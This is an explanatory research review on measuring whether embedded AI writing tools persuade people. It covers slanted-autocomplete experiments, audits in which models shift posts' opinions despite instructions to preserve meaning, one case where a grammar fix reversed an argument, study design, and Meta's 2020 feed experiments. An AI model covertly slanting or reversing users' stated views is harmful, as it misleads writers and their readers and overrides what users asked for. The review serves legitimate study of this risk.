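# Designing platform-scale experiments to detect persuasion by AI writing tools

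## AI writing tools on platforms and how experiments measure influence

An embedded AI writing tool completes, drafts or rewrites a user's text inside a platform's own text box. Email services, word processors, messaging apps and social networks have added such tools. A single language model can help millions of people write, and researchers have begun to ask whether this could shift public opinion.

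*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user who mildly favours AI in schools drafts a post and presses a button marked "Improve my post". The draft reads: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The platform's model rewrites it as a lively call to "embrace the potential of AI", with a promise of a revolution in education for every student. The user publishes the new version because it reads better, so a mild opinion appears as an enthusiastic one. A model that consistently shifts posts towards one side of an issue has a slant, whether or not anyone intended it.

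### Forms of tool and how many people use them

Inline completion is the least conspicuous form of AI writing assistance. Gmail's Smart Compose suggests words as the user types, and pressing Tab accepts them. Google's help page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says that the suggestions are on by default and that language models can reflect human cognitive biases. Word and Outlook also used to show predictions by default, in grey text ahead of the cursor, but Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* reports that users now have to switch them on.

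Other tools draft a whole text from a short prompt. Gmail's Help Me Write does this for email, and Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announces free access for everyone, starting in the United States. Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026) describes a later update that matches the draft to the tone and style of the user's earlier emails.

Rewriting tools revise text the user has already written. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) introduced one that suggests versions of a message in styles such as professional, funny or supportive; it is off by default. Gmail has preset rewrites called Polish, Formalize and Shorten. Since July 2026, users can also type their own instructions, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). The "improve" button in the opening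 case is also a rewriting tool, and LinkedIn offered a real one until July 2026.

Data on how many people use AI writing tools are patchy, and many of the figures come from the companies. Gmail has 3 billion users, but that is only an upper limit on how many use its writing tools. Fortune (2026) reported internal Google data showing that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write took its suggestion, but this figure leaves out everyone who never opened the tool. Grammarly, a writing assistant that people add to other software, claims 40 million daily users, according to Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. In contrast, LinkedIn's chief executive said in 2025 that few members used its writing tool because they did not want their posts to sound AI-written (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn's AI Writing Tool Isn't as 'Popular' as the CEO Thought*).

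The best independent estimate of uptake comes from the petition site Change.org, which built a drafting tool into its petition form in 2023. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, trained a classifier to recognize the tool's output and estimated that AI had generated more than half of the petitions written by people with access to the tool. Uptake evidently depends a great deal on the setting. Most people write a petition only once, as a chore, whereas a LinkedIn post affects the writer's professional reputation.

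AI text is easier to count when all sources are included. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these errors, but the LinkedIn figure is uncorrected. Much of this text probably comes from separate chatbots. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, and most of its writing requests are for changes to text that the user supplies, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.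 None of these figures measures the share of political messages and posts that pass through an embedded tool, which is what an experimenter would most like to know.

### Two routes to public opinion

A slanted tool could change the views of the person writing (the writer effect). Psychologists have known for decades that people who write in favour of a position tend to move towards it, and a tool that supplies the words may set off the same process. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell tested this with slanted autocomplete on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Participants' attitudes moved towards the tool's side, but moved less when participants read similar arguments as a plain list, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Receiving the suggestions while writing therefore seems to add to the effect of the information in them.

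The tool could also change the views of people who read the resulting text. This reader effect depends on writers leaving the tool's slant in place, which they mostly do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote a paragraph on a political question, received an AI version of their opinion, and were asked to edit it until it reflected their view. They changed the AI text only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers to be more extreme based on the AI versions. Another panel of about 8,000 readers moved somewhat further towards a paragraph's position when AI had helped to write it.

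Readers seem poorly equipped to discount AI-altered text. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants detected AI alteration with 49% accuracy, about chance level. The alteration had no detectable effect on how much they trusted a post. Röttger and colleagues found more trust in AI-assisted writers, but they used a money game, a larger sample and political texts, so the two results do not directly conflict.

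A slanted writing tool can influence writers and readers separately. A user who drafts an angry letter with the tool and never sends it may change their own views without affecting anyone else. Another user may accept stronger wording without changing their mind, and the resulting post may still influence a thousand followers.

### Why a small push might matter

A single model behind millions of text boxes pushes everyone the same way, whereas human editors have differing slants that largely cancel out over a large population. Switching between providers may not help much. Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models from five families to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Despite the instruction, the models shifted the opinions expressed, and different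 families did so in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

To work out what such shifts could add up to, they adapted a standard model of opinion in networks. Person *i* holds an opinion *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and revises it in rounds:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λᵢ · *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ · *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here λᵢ is stubbornness, the weight person *i* keeps on their starting opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of contact *j* on person *i*, and these weights add up to 1 for each person. The function *f* represents the tool, which turns what *j* thinks into what *j*'s contacts read. The equation therefore covers the reader effect but not the writer effect.

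How far the tool shifts opinion in the long run depends heavily on stubbornness, λ. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the tool moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so that a first rewritten post reads as 0.53. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, the population settles at about 0.59, and the initial push of 0.03 has nearly tripled. With a stubbornness of 0.8, it settles at about 0.507, and most of the push has vanished. The final shift equals the initial push when stubbornness is about 0.47.

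The mathematics shows that a small slant could accumulate, but it doesn't establish that one does. Real people also ignore most posts and hear from sources unaffected by the tools. In countries with access to Change.org's writing tool, petitions grew about 49% longer at the median and became more alike, and independent raters judged them better written and more persuasive. Yet Corpus and colleagues found no improvement in the share of petitions that attracted signatures or comments. Signing a petition is not the same as changing one's mind, but a large change in text need not produce a large change in the people who read it. Experiments are still needed to test whether writing tools influence people on a mass scale.

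### A small experiment, step by step

Comparing people who use a tool with people who do not would be a poor test of its influence. People who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely both to use the tool and to support AI in schools, so their existing opinions would look like an effect of the tool. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who has access to the tool.

Suppose a platform randomly assigns 1,000 of 2,000 users to get a slanted "improve" button, while the other 1,000, the control group, get an ordinary text box. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including traits nobody measured, so any difference beyond chance comes from the button. A month later, all 2,000 users rate their support for AI in schools from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the group with the button averages 52.

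The difference of 2 points is the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who was offered the button with everyone who was not, including people who had the button and never pressed it. Leaving those people out would bring back the original problem, because people choose whether to press it. Non-use is common even in small experiments. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five and randomly gave some groups one of four AI aids. Of the participants with a chat assistant, 94% tried it, but only 64% of those with suggested replies ever used one. Corpus and colleagues defined their treatment as access to the tool, partly because they could not reliably tell who had used it. They ran a natural experiment, without random assignment, comparing trends across countries after the tool reached the United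 States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia.

If half of the 1,000 users pressed the button, and the offer alone had no effect on the other half, the 2 points come entirely from those who pressed it. The effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points, which researchers call the complier effect.

Whether a 2-point effect is large depends on how much users' answers already vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 25 points and the answers follow a bell curve centered on 50, about two thirds of users fall between 25 and 75. The effect is then 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 SD, which can be compared with an effect from a survey that used a seven-point scale, once that effect is also expressed in SDs.

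Chance could still have put a few more supporters of AI into one group. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For the example, the 95% interval is

2 ± 1.96 × 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000),

or roughly −0.2 to 4.2 points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. This one includes zero, so the result is a null result: the researchers cannot tell their estimate apart from no effect at all. Nor can they exclude an effect of 4 points. With 10,000 users in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to about 1.3 to 2.7, and the null result would become a clear finding.

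Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers ask 20 unrelated questions and the button affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, main outcome, sample size and rules for excluding participants before they collect data. Readers can then check the report against the plan. Joos and colleagues registered a prediction that AI-altered posts would seem more trustworthy, so when they found no difference, readers could see that the prediction had failed. Researchers may change a plan, but they must disclose the change. Röttger and colleagues, for example, state that they replaced their registered measure of editing with a simpler one because writers edited so much less than expected.

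### Feeds as the closest precedent

Experiments on social media feeds have approached the scale that the hypothesis calls for, but no experiment on a writing tool has yet done so. A feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening an app such as Facebook, and feed ranking is the platform's automatic selection and ordering of those posts. Like a writing tool, a ranking system exerts a small influence on very many people at once, and the platform can change it for some users and not others. This has allowed researchers to randomize feeds for tens of thousands of people during an election and survey their political attitudes afterwards. These experiments offer tested solutions to problems that any large trial of a writing tool would face, including recruiting participants and measuring very small effects.

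The analogy with feeds is imperfect because a writing tool changes what people say as well as what they read. Its effects can therefore spread through users' writing to readers who never had the tool, including people in the control group.

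## What controlled experiments show about writers and readers

Smaller experiments have already measured the writer effect and the reader effect that a platform study of a writing tool would look for. The main experiments on writers used tools that researchers slanted on purpose. Experiments on text and readers mostly used ordinary commercial models, which change political writing in several ways that are easy to confuse.

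### The first test of an opinionated assistant

Earlier research had shown that biased suggestions can change what people write in restaurant and film reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change opinions on a public issue. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed them a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. They asked each participant to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned a third of participants to write without help, a third to write with an assistant that suggested text arguing social media is good, and a third to write with one that suggested text arguing it is bad.

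The assistant resembled Gmail's Smart Compose but made longer suggestions. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the software sent the text so far to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and a continuation appeared in grey, letter by letter. Participants could press Tab to accept it word by word. To slant the suggestions, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When participants argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 still followed them, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 then suggested supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of its completions of sentences the participant had already begun. A completion tool that nobody has slanted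 on purpose would probably follow the writer's own argument even more closely.

Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the negative assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the posts by about 0.5 SD. Convenience explains part of this, since the shift was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the shift was still 0.34 SD among people who spent four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

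The survey after the writing task measured the effect on writers. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant, an effect of 0.22 SD. The negative assistant had an effect of 0.19 SD in the other direction. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the positive assistant's effect runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.34 SD, so the true effect could be half as large or half as large again. The control group had no assistant, so comparing against it doesn't show whether an assistant without a slant would also have changed people's answers. However, the two assistants pushed answers in opposite directions, which only the slant can explain.

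Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose views the assistant contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. When Jakesch and colleagues asked what the study was about, only 14% mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions, which suggests that few participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

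The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the task because they feared people would then stick to their first answer. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 SD. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups valid, but the recalled opinions don't reliably show who changed their mind. A platform study could easily avoid this problem.

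### Contested issues, plain lists and warnings

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled this gap and several others in the slanted-autocomplete study mentioned earlier, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. Another group received suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics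 to disguise the purpose.

Dolan reports that people who wrote with the slanted tool were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale, or close to an eighth of the scale's range. If answers had an SD of between 1 and 1.3 points, the effect would be roughly 0.35 to 0.5 SD, about twice what Jakesch and colleagues found for social media. The difference may be because people hold weaker views on standardized testing than on social media, or because the later model's suggestions were more convincing. Either way, the size of the writer effect seems to vary considerably with the topic and the tool.

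Because the autocomplete had a stronger effect than the plain list, Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the tool works partly by leading people to put its viewpoints into their own writing. An earlier version of their preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, stated more cautiously that the additional information in the suggestions does "not fully" explain the influence. This caution is reasonable. Participants read the list once, before they began writing, whereas the suggestions kept arriving as they wrote and responded to what they had just typed. Repetition and timing could therefore account for some of the difference in effect.

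Roughly 30% of the people with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their attitudes also shifted. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose whether to accept suggestions, but the resulting bias probably understates the effect. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from its position than the average participant, yet they finished closer to it than the control group did.

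This result complicates estimates of the complier effect, which are valid only if the offer has no effect on non-users. If reading a suggestion can influence a writer who doesn't accept it, a platform that counts only accepted suggestions as use will divide the average effect of the offer by too small a share of users and overestimate the effect on them. For inline completion, it is better to count anyone who has seen a suggestion as a user. Use is simpler to define for a rewriting button, because people who never press it never see the tool's text.

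The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Dolan reports that participants with the tool moved from their earlier positions towards the side its suggestions supported, while the control group did not move. Many Americans already have firm opinions on these issues, so the effect on writers is not limited to topics people have barely considered.

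The researchers warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They expected this to help because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, but it made no detectable difference. Co-author Mor Naaman is quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* as saying that "nothing helped". The experiment divided about 1,100 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest reduction. But the warnings did not remove the effect, so a platform could not rely on a label to protect its users.

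### How writing with a tool could change a mind

Several psychological processes could produce the writer effect, and Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments were not designed to tell them apart. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their views conflict with what they have just written, which they can relieve by changing their views. Another is self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour, so someone with no firm opinion may read their own post and conclude that they agree with it. A third is biased scanning, in which dwelling on arguments for one side makes those arguments easier to recall later.

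Jakesch and colleagues also considered the more familiar explanations that the assistant supplied good arguments or that participants deferred to it as an authority. The posts already differed in their first sentences, whereas gradual persuasion by new information should have made them drift towards the assistant's side as they went on. Most participants called the assistant knowledgeable, even when it contradicted them, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply.

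Three of the same researchers and a colleague later studied the writing process in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while they watched a replay of their session. The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, using a language model to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics.

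The interviews point to a three-step process. First, a suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer stops thinking to read it. The writer then asks whether they agree with it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. Finally, they adapt it by changing the wording or adding an example from their own life. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's positive stance and argued against it, but still wrote about the points it had raised. Participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

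The logs fit this description. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, and suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had nearly four times the odds of including that topic in their essay. When only the words they typed themselves were counted, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This may explain why people who accept no suggestions can still shift their views, since the tool has influenced what they think about.

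But some of this association must arise because the assistant based its suggestions on the participant's text, so a person who had already begun to write about loneliness would tend to receive suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues note that their work is "not strictly causal" about how these changes in writing change attitudes.

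How long the change lasts should depend on which process causes it. If the tool mainly makes one side's arguments easier to recall, a survey a few minutes later would measure the effect near its peak, and the effect could soon fade as people have other conversations and read other news. If people instead come to see themselves as holding the view, the effect might last longer, particularly if they have posted the view under their own name. A platform study that surveyed users only once, weeks later, could miss the first kind of change.

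### From a laboratory task to a platform

The writer experiments establish that a slanted tool can change attitudes, but their conditions probably made the effect larger than it would be on a platform. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. A commercial tool would rarely push so consistently in one direction unless its owner wanted it to. The researchers also told participants what to write about. On a platform, people who write about fracking are likely to care about it already, and most users never write about it. If one user in ten writes about an issue with the tool and shifts by 0.2 SD, the average shift across all users is only 0.02 SD, leaving aside any effect on readers.

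Participants in the social media experiment received $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and nobody they knew would see the result. People may weigh a suggestion more carefully when colleagues or friends will read what they write. But a public statement is harder to disown than an anonymous one, so an audience could also strengthen the effect on anyone who accepts the suggestion.

Both attitude experiments measured opinions shortly after a single session. Dolan notes that the effect might fade over weeks or build up with repeated use, and these possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about a tool people use every day. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three writer studies, which share much of their method. A similar result from an unconnected team would add more confidence than another from the same group.

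### How ordinary tools change political text

Röttger and colleagues studied how commercial models change the way a text comes across to readers when nobody has asked the models to slant it. They used a paired design in which each writer supplied both a human and an AI version of the same opinion, so differences between writers could not explain any difference in how the two versions came across.

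In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions drawn at random from a list of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. After the writers edited this text, about 10,000 other people rated the human and AI versions on 29 attributes. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which the writer clearly preferred their own version, because those AI texts would be unlikely to reach readers.

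The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. Across the 20 attributes rated on that scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a numerical rating, 6.0 when it received the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, and 4.8 when the instruction was to "rewrite" it. A drafting tool may therefore change readers' perceptions about twice as much as a rewriting tool does.

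Writers did not want to look more extreme, yet they seldom edited the AI text. In a separate experiment with 669 writers, a pop-up notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it to their own. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, although those measured what people believed rather than whether they accepted the AI text.

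Changing the model worked better than warning the user, but it took some effort. Röttger and colleagues first added an instruction to preserve the writer's position. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They then trained two models on their readers' ratings. One predicted how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem, the other did the same for candidate AI paragraphs, and the software chose the candidate whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's. This reduced the increase to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers clearly preferred the AI version also fell, from 59% to 49%. Writers liked sounding confident, and text that seemed more confident to readers also tended to seem more extreme. A company that selects models by user satisfaction therefore has a reason to leave the distortion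 in.

A writing tool can make text more extreme without slanting it toward one side. Suppose two people write posts that score 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from against to in favour. A tool that makes everyone more extreme might change these scores to 0.2 and 0.8, which would make the debate look more polarized but leave the average at 0.5. A slanted tool might change them to 0.4 and 0.8, which would raise the average to 0.6 and make one side look more popular.

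The editing audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for slant. For the rewriting task, they took Twitter posts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against a topic and sampled the two sides evenly, so that a general tendency to make posts more extreme would largely cancel out. They gave the models everyday requests such as "Make the following post more engaging", along with an instruction to preserve voice and meaning. The main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides, because users would be unlikely to publish them. The remaining rewrites shifted posts within their original side, mostly in one direction. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, shifted posts against atheism and in favour of every other topic.

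The opinions that models stated when asked directly poorly predicted the slant of their rewrites (correlation 0.41), and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. Anyone who wants to know a particular tool's slant therefore has to measure it on real edits.

The audit's classifiers scored each text by its similarity to human posts labelled for or against a topic, so a polished style might have shifted the score towards support even when the opinion was unchanged. The researchers checked this by adding ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved as expected. For example, the slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative. The classifiers therefore respond to opinion, although style could still add a constant error. No people took part in the audit, so it cannot show how many of these rewrites users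 would have accepted, but the low editing rate among Röttger's writers suggests that users would have accepted many of them.

### Why one study found more neutral writing

A third study appears to contradict the finding that AI makes opinions more extreme. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to an OpenAI chat model, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 to write without one. Among people who let the model write much of the essay, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group. These people also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result.

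Random assignment determined who had access to the model, but not who relied on it. Of the 55 participants given access, twelve refused to use it for their essay and fewer than 30 used it heavily. People without a strong opinion on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case they would have written more neutral essays even without it. Comparing all 55 with the control group, an intention-to-treat analysis, would avoid this problem but would not isolate the effect of heavy use.

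The difference in tasks offers a more interesting explanation. Röttger's writers had to state a position before the model wrote text expressing it. In the essay study, a person could give the model the question without saying what to argue, and chat models often answer open questions by setting out both sides. The measures also differed. A language model classified the essays as for, against or neutral, whereas Röttger's readers judged how extreme each writer seemed. The same tool could plausibly make a committed writer sound more extreme and an undecided one sound more neutral.

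Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an editing test that is closer to the audit of Twitter posts. They had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT, using comments from a human expert. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly towards support for self-driving cars. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models could alter the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the corrected version, this became the opposite claim, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

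This test covers only one topic, and the researchers judged the direction of the change partly from their own reading of examples. But like the audit, it shows that a model editing a finished argument can change its position even if the user has asked it not to. Results from a tool that answers open questions may therefore be of little use in a platform experiment on a button that polishes finished posts.

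### What AI-assisted text does to its readers

Röttger and colleagues followed their main study with two experiments on whether the altered text changes what readers do and think. In the first, 802 readers each received 20 pence and could pass some of it to the author of a paragraph. They were told the author would receive three times what they passed on and could then return a share. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, which suggests they trusted its author more.

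The second experiment measured persuasion. Nearly 8,000 readers rated their agreement with five propositions, each time before and after reading a paragraph. Four of the paragraphs argued a position, and the fifth was about something unrelated, such as coral reefs. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position argued than the human ones did. If the SD were 25 points, as in the earlier example of AI in schools, the effect would be about 0.06 SD from one paragraph, measured immediately after reading.

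The advantage came entirely from the paragraphs that AI had changed most. In those, the AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive than the human one, while in the paragraphs it had changed least there was no detectable difference. The main study found that AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the most altered pairs probably included many poor human paragraphs that were easy to improve on. The result therefore doesn't show that distortion itself persuades people. All of the AI paragraphs in this experiment began as bullet points. A tool that polishes a finished post changes less, and its effect on readers may be smaller.

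These figures measure an increase in persuasiveness, whichever side a paragraph takes. If supporters and opponents of a policy use the tool equally and reach similar audiences, their gains will largely offset each other, and average opinion may barely move. It would move if one side used the tool more, or if the tool also slanted what both sides wrote.

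## Feed experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

The largest feed experiments changed what people saw for weeks during a presidential election and then asked about their politics, whereas the writer experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single task. These feed experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 more researchers to join it, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Meta paid for the research and helped shape its questions, but the lead academics made the final decisions on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any results.

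### From invitation to estimate

Three of the experiments changed the order or content of the feed and followed the same timetable, which *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. In August and September 2020, Meta placed a survey invitation at the top of American adults' feeds. According to Iyer, 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 193,880 of them (1.3%) consented. They agreed to complete five surveys and share records of their activity on the platform. The researchers also invited them to let software track their internet use elsewhere.

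Participants completed the first two surveys between 31 August and 23 September. The researchers then sorted them into blocks and randomly assigned people within each block to an altered feed or an ordinary one, without telling them which they had. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December. Throughout this period, Facebook logged which posts each person saw and which they clicked, liked, reshared or commented on.

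The other three surveys took place in October, in the two weeks after election day, and in December. The attitude results come from the last two, which participants answered while their feeds were still altered. Surveys taken then can detect an effect that would fade soon after exposure stops, but they cannot show whether an effect would last.

The researchers had surveyed all participants beforehand, so they could adjust for existing differences between participants and make their estimates more precise. Jakesch and colleagues could not do this in their writing experiment. However, some people drop out when a study uses repeated surveys. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, 82.6% of eligible participants (23,377 of 28,296) completed at least one survey after the election.

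The volunteers differed from typical Facebook users. About half had a college degree, 54% were Democrats or leaned that way, and they used Facebook more than most people do. The researchers corrected for this with weights. If a group makes up 10% of the sample but 20% of all users, each member's answers count double. The weighted result estimates the average effect on Facebook's users, and the unweighted result estimates it for the people who took part. Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few heavily weighted people can sway the result. It also corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured, so the 1.3% who volunteered may still respond differently from everyone else.

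The researchers preregistered their analysis before they had access to the data and adjusted their significance tests for the number of outcomes. They also borrowed a stopping rule from clinical trials and planned to end the experiment before election day if an altered feed affected participants' welfare far more than expected.

### Putting the newest posts first

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm with a rule that showed the newest posts first. The experiment had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

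People found the chronological feed less engaging, spending about 21% less time on Facebook than the control group and about 11% less on Instagram. Iyer gives the reduction as 73%, but that figure is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook than the average monthly user. People spent some of the time saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube.

The content of the feed also changed. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Political content increased on both platforms. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources with opposing politics fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences rose.

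Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarization (how far apart the two parties' supporters are on policy questions) or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

The treatment changed many things at once, and some of them could have offset each other. For instance, more posts from untrustworthy sources might increase hostility between the parties, while fewer insults might reduce it. The null result therefore applies to the combined changes and doesn't show that each one is harmless. Solomon Messing also points out, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, that the ranking algorithm showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, so switching to the chronological feed wasn't a clean way to remove a "filter bubble".

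### Removing reshared posts

The second experiment kept the ranking algorithm but removed every reshared post from participants' Facebook feeds for three months. *Reshares* are posts that users pass on from someone else, and critics often blame them for spreading inflammatory material. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that they also carry much of the news. Political news fell from about 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by about a third. Participants clicked and reacted less, and visited fewer partisan news sites.

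By comparison, the time people spent on Facebook fell by only about 5%. Iyer reports that the control group spent 73% more time there than the average monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares did not detectably change polarization, trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence.

Participants without reshares did know less about recent news. This effect was clear in the sample but less certain for Facebook users as a whole once the researchers applied the weights. Because the surveys detected this effect of the altered feed, the null results for attitudes such as polarization were not simply a failure of the treatment or the questionnaire.

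### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues tested the theory that social media polarizes people by surrounding them with others who agree. Facebook software scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. The researchers counted sources scoring 0.4 or below as liberal and 0.6 or above as conservative. For a conservative participant, Facebook pushed all posts from conservative friends, pages and groups down the feed, including nonpolitical posts. It did this as strongly as it could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty.

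On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. This reduced the like-minded share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from politically neutral sources rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share from sources on the other side rose by about 7. Exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation also fell.

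Participants partly resisted the change. Compared with the control group, they saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to respond to each one they saw, and they were less likely to respond to any given post from the other side. Their total time on Facebook did not detectably change, which makes this experiment easier to interpret than the chronological feed experiment, where people both saw different posts and spent less time looking at them.

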